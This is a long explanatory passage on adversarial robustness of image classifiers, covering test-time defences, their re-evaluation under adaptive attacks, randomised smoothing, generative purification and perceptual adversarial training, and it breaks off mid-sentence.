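A defender who adds a signal after the attack must compute it from an image the attacker may already have changed, without knowing the correct label. Two such signals seemed to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.5 and 18.7 percentage points, but the gains disappeared once researchers attacked the signal and the network together. Adding random noise to copies of the image and taking a vote over the network's predictions gives a guarantee, but only against small changes. Cleaning the image with a generative model has kept part of its reported robustness in some tests.

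### The attacker can plan for the signal

Let z be the image that arrives, s(z) the signal that the defender computes from it, and f the classifier. The system's prediction is:

F(z) = f(z + s(z))

As with any purifier, an attacker who knows how the defender computes s can attack F as a whole. The signal helps only if F gets fewer images in the perturbation set wrong than f does.

A defender who knew the correct label could run PGD in reverse to lower the loss for that label. The label isn't available at test time, so the defender needs some other evidence of the correct class. One defence from 2021 relies on the network's current prediction, and another treats all the classes alike.

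### Strengthening the network's own guess

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, put an extra step in front of a trained classifier. This "anti-adversary layer" works as follows:

1. Classify the image and note the predicted class.
2. Take two gradient steps that lower the loss for that class, each changing every value by 0.15, or about 38 colour levels.
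3. Classify the altered image.

The layer can be added without retraining the classifier. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 60.5% to 79.2%, and clean accuracy stayed at 88.3%. It also raised an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7% against an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

However, the layer almost never changes the predicted class. The signal makes the network more confident in whichever class it already predicts, so if an attack has turned "cat" into "dog", the network becomes more confident that it sees a dog. F and f therefore have practically the same adversarial examples. Alfarra and colleagues describe the network's own robust accuracy as a lower limit for the defended system, but they also accept that any image that fools the network still fools it with the layer added, which makes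 that accuracy an upper limit too. The true figure for their best result is therefore at most about 60.5%.

AutoAttack missed the other adversarial examples because the layer hides the attacker's progress. If an attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 99% to 60%, the layer pushes it back to almost 100%, so the attacker sees no improvement and the gradient nearly vanishes.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) used an attack based only on the predicted label, which the layer doesn't affect. Accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. Attacks computed on the network alone lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

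Alfarra and colleagues argue that real attackers usually see only a system's outputs, and that the layer is most valuable against such attackers. The layer obstructs attacks that use the network's confidence scores, but it gave no protection against the label-only attack, which needs no more access than an ordinary user of an online service has.

The layer can't help against new attack families either, because the signal strengthens any wrong prediction the network makes, whether the attack uses small pixel changes, warping or snow.

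### Raising the loss for every class

Hedge Defense, which Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, proposed, doesn't commit to one class. It looks for a signal s, with no value above 8/255, that makes this sum as large as possible:

L(f(z + s), class 1) + L(f(z + s), class 2) + … + L(f(z + s), class C)

The search uses 20 steps of PGD from a random starting point. In effect, the defender attacks all C classes at once, including the correct one.

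Wu and colleagues expect the signal to weaken the false classes before the correct one. Adversarial training trains the network to keep the loss for the correct label low throughout the neighbourhood of each image, which makes that loss fairly flat. It doesn't flatten the losses for false labels, which can be much steeper. When the program adds up the gradients, the steep losses determine the direction, so the signal moves the image away from the false classes.

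They illustrate this with images that consist of a single number x and belong to the positive class if x is above 0. Suppose that, for positive images, each unit increase in x raises the positive class's score by 1 and lowers the negative class's score by 10. The network has learned to put the boundary at 0.2 instead of 0.

An attacker who can move an image by at most 1 moves it from 1.1 to 0.1, and the network misclassifies it as negative. Hedge Defense then moves the image in the direction that lowers the sum of the two scores. Moving right by 1 lowers the negative score by 10 and raises the positive score by only 1, so the signal returns the image to 1.1, where the network classifies it correctly. Wu and colleagues point out that if the positive score had the steeper slope instead, the signal would push the image further into the wrong class.

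The example gives each class a separate score, whereas a real network's probabilities must add up to 1. With two classes, where the first has probability p, the sum of the losses is −log p − log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows as the network becomes more confident in either class. Small steps that increase the sum therefore strengthen the current guess, right or wrong, much as the anti-adversary layer does. With more classes, the signal can change the guess more easily, but the objective still rewards confidence in general rather than confidence in the correct class.

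The table gives accuracies in per cent for the strongest CIFAR-10 network that Wu and colleagues tested. They compared Hedge Defense with random noise of the same maximum size. In the last row, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all nine attacks they used.

| Test | No signal | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.1 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| PGD | 69.2 | 69.3 | 71.4 |
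| AutoAttack | 66.2 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| Square Attack | 71.8 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| All nine attacks | 66.2 | 66.2 | 68.6 |

The largest gain is against Square Attack, but this gain can be misleading. Square Attack stops as soon as it succeeds, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where even random noise may move it back. In an ordinary network with no defence, random noise raised accuracy from almost zero to 84.4% against an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, but accuracy against PGD stayed at zero.

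These attacks also targeted the network alone, and the defender added the signal afterwards. Wu and colleagues justify this by saying that attacks are much weaker when computed through the signal, and they report that the defence withstood several attacks designed with knowledge of it. But an attack that gets weaker when it accounts for the defence may simply be following bad gradients.

### Testing the signal and the network together

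Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that adjust the image or the network at test time. For Hedge Defense, they attacked a shortened version of the procedure, averaging over its random starting points, and then used the resulting images against the full version.

They also found a flaw in earlier tests. AutoAttack normally returns the original image when it can't find an adversarial one. Several research teams had run it on the network without their defence, then tested the defence on the resulting images. If the network was already robust, most of those images were unaltered, so the teams were largely measuring clean accuracy.

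The table shows six of the nine defences on CIFAR-10, with L-infinity attacks at 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column compares the running time with that of the network alone.

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46 times |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8 times |
| Changing the image until an attack detector accepts it | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40 times |
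| Restoring natural structure that attacks disturb | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407 times |
| Making predictions on two altered copies agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518 times |
| Adding noise, then removing it | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176 times |

The first four defences use adversarially trained networks, and none of them improved on the network alone. Hedge Defense lowered accuracy by 2 points here, but made almost no difference on two other networks (59.2% with and without it on one, and 45.2% against 45.0% on the other). Its random starting point and 20 steps therefore give no measurable benefit, at 46 times the running time.

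Unlike the other rows, the last one shows a large gain. Adding noise and then removing it raised an undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, though this is only half the reported figure. Part of the gain could still be due to the attack missing some adversarial examples. Adversarial training achieves higher accuracy in a fraction of the running time.

All these attacks were unseen because they used new search methods designed with knowledge of the defence. They stayed within an ordinary L-infinity budget, so the results for the other five defences don't show how those defences would handle warping or snow.

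### Adding the signal before the attacker acts

The defender's position improves a great deal if the signal comes first. Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, consider someone who uploads a photograph that an attacker may intercept on the way. Before uploading it, the user's software does the following:

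1. Classify the clean photograph and keep the predicted label.
2. Start from a random image within the signal's budget of the photograph.
3. Run several PGD attacks on this image and calculate their average loss for the label.
4. Change the image so as to lower that loss, pull it back within the budget, and repeat from step 3.
5. Upload the result and delete the original.

The signal therefore changes the photograph so that even attacked versions of it keep the predicted label. The software has no access to the true label, but its prediction comes from a clean image and is usually right. If the prediction is wrong, the signal helps preserve the wrong label under attack.

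The table gives accuracies in per cent for adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack. The signal and the attack always have the same budget. An aware attacker knows about the signal and tries to reconstruct the original photograph.

| Dataset and attack | Clean images | No signal | Signal, unaware attacker | Signal, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 86.7 | 51.7 | 81.7 | 86.7 |
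| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 90.9 | 71.2 | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 56.2 | 27.5 | 47.1 | 56.2 |
| ImageNet, L2 3.0 | 55.0 | 27.6 | 43.3 | 37.5 |

If the network were linear, the attack would exactly cancel a signal of equal budget, as with patterns on physical objects, and accuracy under attack would equal clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the L-infinity attack is within 5 points of its clean accuracy.

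The aware attacker does worse than the unaware one under both L-infinity attacks because of a rule in the test. Moon and colleagues require the aware attacker's image to differ from the original photograph by no more than the attack budget, but the attacker has never seen that photograph. The attacker's reconstructions were too inaccurate to meet this rule, so every L-infinity attack counted as a failure. A real attacker who has intercepted the upload may not care how close the result is to a deleted photograph. The lower of the last two figures in each row is therefore the safer estimate, and it is still 8 to 30 points above the accuracy with no signal.

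Moon and colleagues also trained networks for use with the signal. On ImageNet with L2 attacks, this raised accuracy against an attacker who knows about the signal from 37.5% to 47.5%, and clean accuracy from about 55% to 61.6%. With this training, the network only has to be robust on photographs that the signal has already improved.

In each test, though, the software computed the signal against the same kind of attack that the attacker then used. An attacker who warps the photograph also moves the signal's pixels, and these results don't show whether the signal would still work after the warp.

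### Random noise and a vote

Randomised smoothing needs neither a clean image nor a guess at the label. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the commonest answer. Moon and colleagues define the smoothed classifier as:

smoothed prediction at x = the class y with the highest probability that f(x + n) = y

Here n is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ on every value. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise but run without the vote had no accuracy under a strong attack. With the vote, a small change to the image can shift the probabilities only slightly, for any network.

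Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how slowly. Let pA be the probability that the network gives the leading class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ the reverse of that function. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r, then:

new probability of the leading class ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ )

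new probability of the runner-up ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ )

The leading class is sure to stay ahead as long as the first limit is above the second. Solving for r gives the guaranteed radius:

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

For example, let σ be 0.5, pA 0.9 and pB 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. After an L2 attack of size 0.3, the leading class still has at least 75% of the vote and the runner-up at most 25%.

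The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the change, so it covers PGD, random search, adaptive attacks and methods not yet invented, provided the result lies within 0.64 of the original. This avoids the problem that defeated Hedge Defense. In practice the defender estimates pA and pB from a sample, often about a thousand noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

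The guarantee does not apply outside the radius, and the radius is small. An L-infinity attack on a CIFAR-10 image can change all 3,072 values, so its L2 norm can reach ε × √3,072, or about 55 times ε. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers L-infinity budgets only up to about 3/255. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers only budgets of less than half a colour level. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1, which gives an L2 distance of 1.73, almost three times the radius. A slight warp of a picture with sharp edges easily produces a larger distance.

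More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. Moon and colleagues tested a smoothed CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25. Its clean accuracy was 82.8%, and it classified 55.6% of images correctly with a guarantee out to an L2 distance of 0.5. On ImageNet, with σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 47.0%, and the network classified only 12.7% of images correctly with a guarantee out to a distance of 3.0.

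Their pre-emptive signal raised these guaranteed figures to 78.0% and 27.9% by changing each photograph so that the vote is less close. The two methods combine well because the guarantee applies to whatever image the attacker starts from.

### Removing the attack with a generative model

Smoothing classifies noisy images directly. Purification by denoising also adds noise, but then uses a generative model to produce a clean-looking image from the result. The noise should mask the attacker's pattern, and the model, trained on photographs, should fill in natural detail in its place.

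The noise only partly erases the attack. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the attack makes the largest change allowed by an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (an L2 norm of 1.74), someone who knows both the clean image and the attacked one could tell which of them a noisy copy came from more than 99.9% of the time. The defence therefore depends on whether the remaining information about the attack affects the generative model's output.

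The method in the last row of the re-test used noise of this size. Its designers had attacked it with approximate gradients, computed as if the denoiser did nothing. Croce and colleagues computed the real gradients through the denoiser and averaged them over many random draws, which cut accuracy from 69.7% to 33.7%.

AToP, the method of Lin and colleagues, adds adversarial training, but applies it to the purifier instead of the classifier. In one version, an image goes through these steps:

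1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.
2. Make four copies and blank out a different quarter of the small patches in each.
3. Have a generative model fill in the blanks.
4. Assemble the filled-in patches into one image, so that every pixel comes from the model.
5. Classify that image with an ordinary classifier.

To train the purifier, Lin and colleagues attack the images with the fast gradient sign method. They then adjust the generative model, but not the classifier, to reduce the model's original loss plus a tenth of the classifier's loss on the purified image. The original loss is lower when pictures are realistic and faithful.

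On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 59.6% to 72.9%, with 90.6% on clean images. Another purifier's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 59.2% under L-infinity attacks, the kind used in training, and from 45.1% to 65.4% under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, which were not used in training. The larger gain on the unseen attack is encouraging, because adversarial training of a classifier often helps more against the attack used in training. Lin and colleagues credit the noise and blanked patches, which disrupt any fine pattern, whichever attack produced it. They also tested the spatial attack StAdv and conclude that the defence generalises to unseen attacks.

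This explanation is less convincing for large, visible changes. Snow or a wood-grain overlay survives moderate noise and looks like part of a natural photograph, so a model that restores natural detail is unlikely to remove it. A warped outline may also survive.

The test was also fairly weak. Lin and colleagues used 512 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and relied on AutoAttack with averaging over random draws. Their comparison lists 70.6% for an earlier purifier by Nie and colleagues (2022), which uses a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise in many small steps.

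*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lee and Kim later defeated the diffusion purifier. Lee and Kim then proposed an improved version, but tested it only against the attack that had broken the old one. Räber and colleagues expect an attack designed for the new version to lower its accuracy too. Diffusion models are slow to run, so attacking them takes a lot of computation, but an attacker with more computing power can overcome that. AToP's 72.9% needs to be re-tested in the same way before anyone can rely on it.

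### Compression that invents detail

Räber and colleagues studied a purifier that needs less computation, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and early work suggested that this removes attacks. Later researchers defeated this defence by making the compression step differentiable. Newer compression programs use neural networks, and some of these invent plausible detail to replace what they discarded, such as the texture of leaves on a tree. Räber and colleagues call this property realism.

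They attacked several such programs together with an ImageNet ResNet-50. Some attacks used the program's own gradients, and others used gradients from a second network that imitated the program. Two of the programs, CRDR and MRIC, let the user choose how much realistic detail to invent. The table gives accuracies in per cent at three L-infinity budgets.

| Compression | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
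| JPEG | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0 | 21.1 | 6.4 |

More realistic reconstructions gave higher accuracy every time. Räber and colleagues suggest this is because the pictures stay close to the photographs the classifier learned from, and because the invented detail covers up the attacker's pattern. They argue that gradient masking doesn't explain the result.

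The figures at 4/255 and 8/255 are similar to the 38.9% and 23.9% that Kaufmann and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, although here the classifier had no adversarial training. The comparison is rough because the attack settings differed. The attacks on compression normally ran for only 10 steps, and longer attacks have sharply lowered the scores of other defences. MRIC was tested only against PGD, so its figures are less reliable than CRDR's. The tests also cover only L-infinity attacks, and a compression program trained to preserve what a picture shows would presumably preserve snow and warped shapes rather than remove them.

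### The multi-resolution defence of 2024

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence that combines several of these ideas and needs no adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts of the defence.

First, the program makes several copies of the image and shrinks each to a different resolution. It adds noise to each copy, enlarges it again and adds more noise, then gives the whole stack to the network. An attacker's pattern would have to work at every resolution at once.

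Second, the network makes a separate prediction from several of its layers instead of only the last one. Third, a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate. Here are invented scores from three layers, where an attack has made the third very confident in "dog":

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
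| Average | 3.7 | 6 | −0.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The average favours "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives "cat" 0, 0 and −10 and "dog" −2, −1 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes one of the middle scores for each class, here the second highest, so "cat" wins with 0 against −1. The released program takes the third highest score.

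Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. As further evidence, they started from a blank image and changed it without limit to raise the score for "cat", and cat-like features appeared. Earlier researchers had seen this in adversarially trained networks. It suggested that the defence relied on features people can see and that its gradients were usable.

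Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the released code and found two signs of gradient masking. First, the loss fluctuated sharply between neighbouring images, mainly because of the random noise. Second, when they modified the network so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby, the original attack found only 60% of these examples.

They then built a stronger attack from known techniques. The table gives accuracies in per cent as they added each one.

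| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaging over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second attack, for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The biggest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from computing the attack with CrossMax removed. The resulting images still fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had mostly made the adversarial examples harder to find. The cat-like pictures were real but poor evidence of robustness, because they came from changes of unlimited size, whereas an attacker limited to 8/255 needs only one small change that works.

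An earlier version of the re-evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, had a serious error, which Fort found. It ran several attacks in a row and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's output, so the total change could be many times larger than 8/255. The corrected version saves the finished images and uses a separate program to check them against the original defence.

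The corrected figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so their margin of error is about 6 or 7 points, far too small to explain the difference from the original claims. But they apply only to the version without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported higher robustness from larger networks that combined their method with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues could not attack those networks because neither the networks nor their training code was public.

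## Can human perception define robustness to every attack?

Researchers tested each of the defences above against a list of attacks, but an attacker can always use one that isn't on the list. Another approach starts from the fact that people still recognise the object after any of these attacks. If a defender could describe every change that leaves an object recognisable to people, training against all of them would also cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

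The argument depends on three claims:

- An altered image counts as an attack only if people still see the same class in it.
- A program can compute a distance between images such that every image within some limit keeps its class, and every possible attack lies within that limit.
- Training can make the network classify every image within the limit correctly.

The claim about distance can fail in two ways. The limit may include a picture of another class, in which case training teaches the network to misclassify that picture. Training may also miss a picture whose class is still obvious under heavy snow, because the picture lies beyond the limit. Raising the limit includes more snowy pictures, but also more pictures of other classes.

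### Training against everything that looks similar

Laidlaw and colleagues built a defence on a narrower version of this argument. They count an altered image as an attack only if people can't tell it from the original, which leaves out visible changes such as patches. Ideally they would limit the attacker by how different two images look to a person, but no program can compute that exactly. They use an approximation called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how a neural network responds to the two images:

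1. Pass both images through the network and record the outputs of its layers.
2. At each position in a layer, treat the outputs as a vector and scale it to length 1.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the results from all layers into one long list of numbers, φ(x).

The distance between two images is then the straight-line distance between their lists:

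d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The original LPIPS also weighted the outputs using human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out because the distance works well without them.

To check the distance against human vision, the researchers showed people an original image and an attacked one, for a second each with a short blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. With AlexNet, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed it. Even a network with random parameters gave a higher correlation than the L2 norm.

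This is good evidence that LPIPS ranks attacks by how noticeable they are. But the correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so the distance could still be wrong for many individual images. People also said only whether they saw a difference, not which class they saw.

The attacker's search now has to respect a limit that a neural network defines. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) does this with a penalty. It looks for the altered image x̃ that makes the following as large as possible:

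(highest wrong-class score − correct-class score) − λ × max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

If the limit ε is 0.5 and λ is 10, an image at a distance of 0.4 incurs no penalty and an image at 0.7 loses 2 points. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a successful image within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this search in the usual min-max training. It doesn't search for the best λ and sometimes exceeds the limit, which matters less in training than in a test.

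The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. "All four" is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every one of the L-infinity, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks. The last column gives accuracy under LPA with a distance limit of 0.5. Perceptual training can measure distance with either the network being trained or a separate AlexNet.

| Training | Clean images | L-infinity | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
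|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four attacks, using the worst for each image | 84.0 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training uses none of the four attacks, but it matches or beats joint training on all of them and takes a quarter of the time. Both versions resist recolouring better than a network trained on recolouring alone, which scores 65.0%. On ImageNet-100, 32.5% of images survived five attacks after perceptual training, compared with 12.3% after the best training on a single norm. Clean accuracy was 72.6%, about 3 points lower.

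Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by comparing distances. Attacks that are about equally noticeable to people have similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 and L-infinity norms, so a single LPIPS limit can cover them all. Nearly every image vulnerable to an L2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to LPA. The method needs this overlap to work, but the overlap also means that training probably covered many of the changes used in the tests.

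The last column shows a more serious problem, because the best accuracy under LPA is only 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. Training against all images within a perceptual distance therefore did not make the network classify all of them correctly. It gave useful protection against several familiar attacks, but a direct search for similar-looking images still found errors almost every time.

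### The test on ImageNet-UA

The ImageNet-UA attacks are a harder test of the general argument because many of their changes are easy to see. Kaufmann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a 100-class version of the benchmark and measured their UA2:

| Training | UA2 |
|---|---|
| Best norm-based adversarial training | 22.6 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 26.2 |
| Perceptual adversarial training with variation regularisation | 29.5 |

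Perceptual training adds 3.6 points to UA2, and Dai and colleagues' penalty on feature variation adds another 3.3. Perceptual training added much more, 20 points, on the five attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues, although that figure counts only images classified correctly under every attack, while UA2 is a mean.

Part of the reason may be that snow, wood grain and coloured polygons are easy to see, even though people still name the object correctly. A set limited to imperceptible changes therefore excludes most of these attacks. *Position* (2024) makes this criticism of research on unforeseen attacks in general, and asks whether generative models could learn a wider range of realistic changes to train on.

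### Small changes that alter the class

The limit must be higher to include visible changes, and the set may then contain images that people put in another class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens to a network trained on such a set. An invariance-based adversarial example changes people's answer but not the network's, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

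A distance that avoids both problems must always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever x₁ has the same class as x and x₂ has a different one

Suppose a handwritten 3 becomes a 5 after a change of size 4, but sliding the 3 sideways is a change of size 7. This distance breaks the rule because the change that alters the digit is smaller than the one that preserves it. A network robust only to changes smaller than 4 may misread the shifted 3, while one robust to changes up to 7 must call the 5 a 3. A network robust to changes up to 5 could make both errors.

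Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this conflict is as hard as solving the whole classification task. Someone who had such a distance could keep one labelled picture of each class and give every new image the label of the closest picture. By the rule above, a new cat image would always be closer to the cat picture than to the picture of a dog or a ship, so the labels would always be right. They would already have a perfect classifier and would not need to train a robust one.

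The proof covers LPIPS as well as the norms. Two changes to a picture of a digit could have the same LPIPS distance even though only one of them turns it into a different digit. In an invented example using one layer with 50 by 50 positions, a stroke that turns one digit into another might move the scaled outputs by 1 at only 25 of the 2,500 positions, which gives a distance of √(25/2,500), or 0.1. A slight haze over the picture might move the outputs by 0.1 at every position, which also gives 0.1.

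Tramèr and colleagues tested the conflict on MNIST digits, the only dataset on which networks resist large changes. Their program takes a digit, finds the training image of another class that is most similar after small rotations and shifts, and changes the digit towards it within a set limit. They made 100 images for each kind of change and showed them to 40 people along with ordinary digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for the image. Changing about 26 pixels on average succeeded on 55% of images. L-infinity changes of 0.3 and 0.4 succeeded on 21% and 37% of images, respectively.

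The table shows how often three networks gave the same label as people on the images whose class had changed, in per cent.

| Network | A few pixels changed | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Trained on L-infinity attacks, budget 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Trained on L2 attacks, budget 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |

The network trained on L-infinity attacks never matched people's labels on changes of 0.3. It kept the original label, as it had been trained to do for every change of that size. The middle column covers only about 20 images, so its exact figures are uncertain, but both defended networks did worse than the undefended one in every column. In a further test, networks trained with larger budgets matched people's labels less often.

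Even a network with a mathematical guarantee can keep its original label after a change that makes people see a different digit. One defence has a proof that at least 87% of test images keep their correct label under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On 100 images that a program altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and the network agreed with people on 12% of them. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change of that size alters the digit.

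Such networks can still score well on ordinary test digits, because the dataset contains features that are too robust. For instance, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST picture helps predict whether it is an 8, and L-infinity changes of 0.4 barely affect that prediction, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

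This problem is probably less serious at the budgets researchers use on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, but its L-infinity norm is 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. They expect the conflict to appear once networks resist larger changes, especially in pictures of small objects. A defender who wants to cover every attack has to allow for such changes, because snow and warping can change pixel values by much more than 16/255.

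### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS measures distance with a neural network, which an attacker can also try to fool. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used NIGHTS, a dataset in which each item has a reference image, two other images, and people's choice of which one looks more like the reference. A good distance is smaller for the image people chose. The attacker makes a small change to the reference so that the other image has the smaller distance.

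The table shows percentage agreement with people, where guessing would score 50%. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. DreamSim combines three networks and was trained on human judgements, and R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS. The robust CLIP networks had extra adversarial training on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Distance | No attack | L-infinity attack, 4/255 | L2 attack, budget 3 |
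|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, also trained on human judgements | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

The attacks reversed almost every choice made by the best ordinary distances. This comparison does not include LPIPS, but Croce and colleagues cite earlier work in which it also failed under attack.

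An unreliable distance can harm perceptual training in two ways. If it is too small for a clearly different image, training pushes the network to ignore a visible difference. If it is too large for an image that looks unchanged to people, the image falls outside the training set. That may partly explain why perceptual training gives only about 30% accuracy against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.0% for training directly on those attacks.

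Robust CLIP is a large improvement, and gradient masking doesn't seem to explain its scores, since more attack steps made little difference and Square Attack did no better than the gradient-based attack. Robust CLIP was less successful on BAPPS, a collection of small image patches with blur, noise and other damage, where its agreement with people fell from 74.1% to 26.8% under the L-infinity attack.

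Croce and colleagues also tested only norm-bounded attacks, so the distance may not stay accurate under an attack that moves or recolours the image in a new way. A defender who uses the distance to cover every attack needs the distance itself to be robust to unlisted attacks.

### How long people look at an image

The argument also leaves out viewing time, which can change what a person sees. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by random black-and-white patterns. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

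The researchers designed the changes to fool ten neural networks at once, because attacks that fool many networks often fool others too. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the human eye does. The changes could move each colour value by up to 32 levels, which is four times the common limit of 8 and large enough for people to notice.

People made more mistakes on these images than on clean ones. To check whether the added patterns had only made the images harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also tested each pattern upside down. The flipped patterns contain the same amount of contrast and detail, but people made fewer mistakes with them than with the unflipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and weaker for spiders and snakes.

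In another test, neither of the two options was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed the networks towards "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of images, people chose the class the pattern targeted more than half the time. The patterns therefore influenced which class people chose, as well as how often they were wrong.

With more time, people could see the true class of most of the images. So the experiment is weak evidence that adversarial examples fool people in everyday conditions, and it didn't test the smaller changes that most defences face. But it shows that patterns computed from neural networks can mean something to people. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that some non-robust features overlap with meaningful ones.

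The limit a defender sets on perceptual distance then depends on viewing conditions, such as how long people look at an image. Laidlaw and colleagues gave people one second per image, and a limit based on such quick glances would allow larger changes than one based on careful study. In a few cases even the correct class is uncertain. Elsayed and colleagues show a picture of a cat that still looks like a dog after a long look, and ask whether it should count as a dog or as a cat that fools people.

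### Images on which robust networks disagree

If adversarial training taught networks to see classes as people do, robust networks should agree with people on unusual images too. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images on which two robust networks give different answers. They used four ImageNet classifiers, all trained on L-infinity attacks at 4/255, and made each image as follows:

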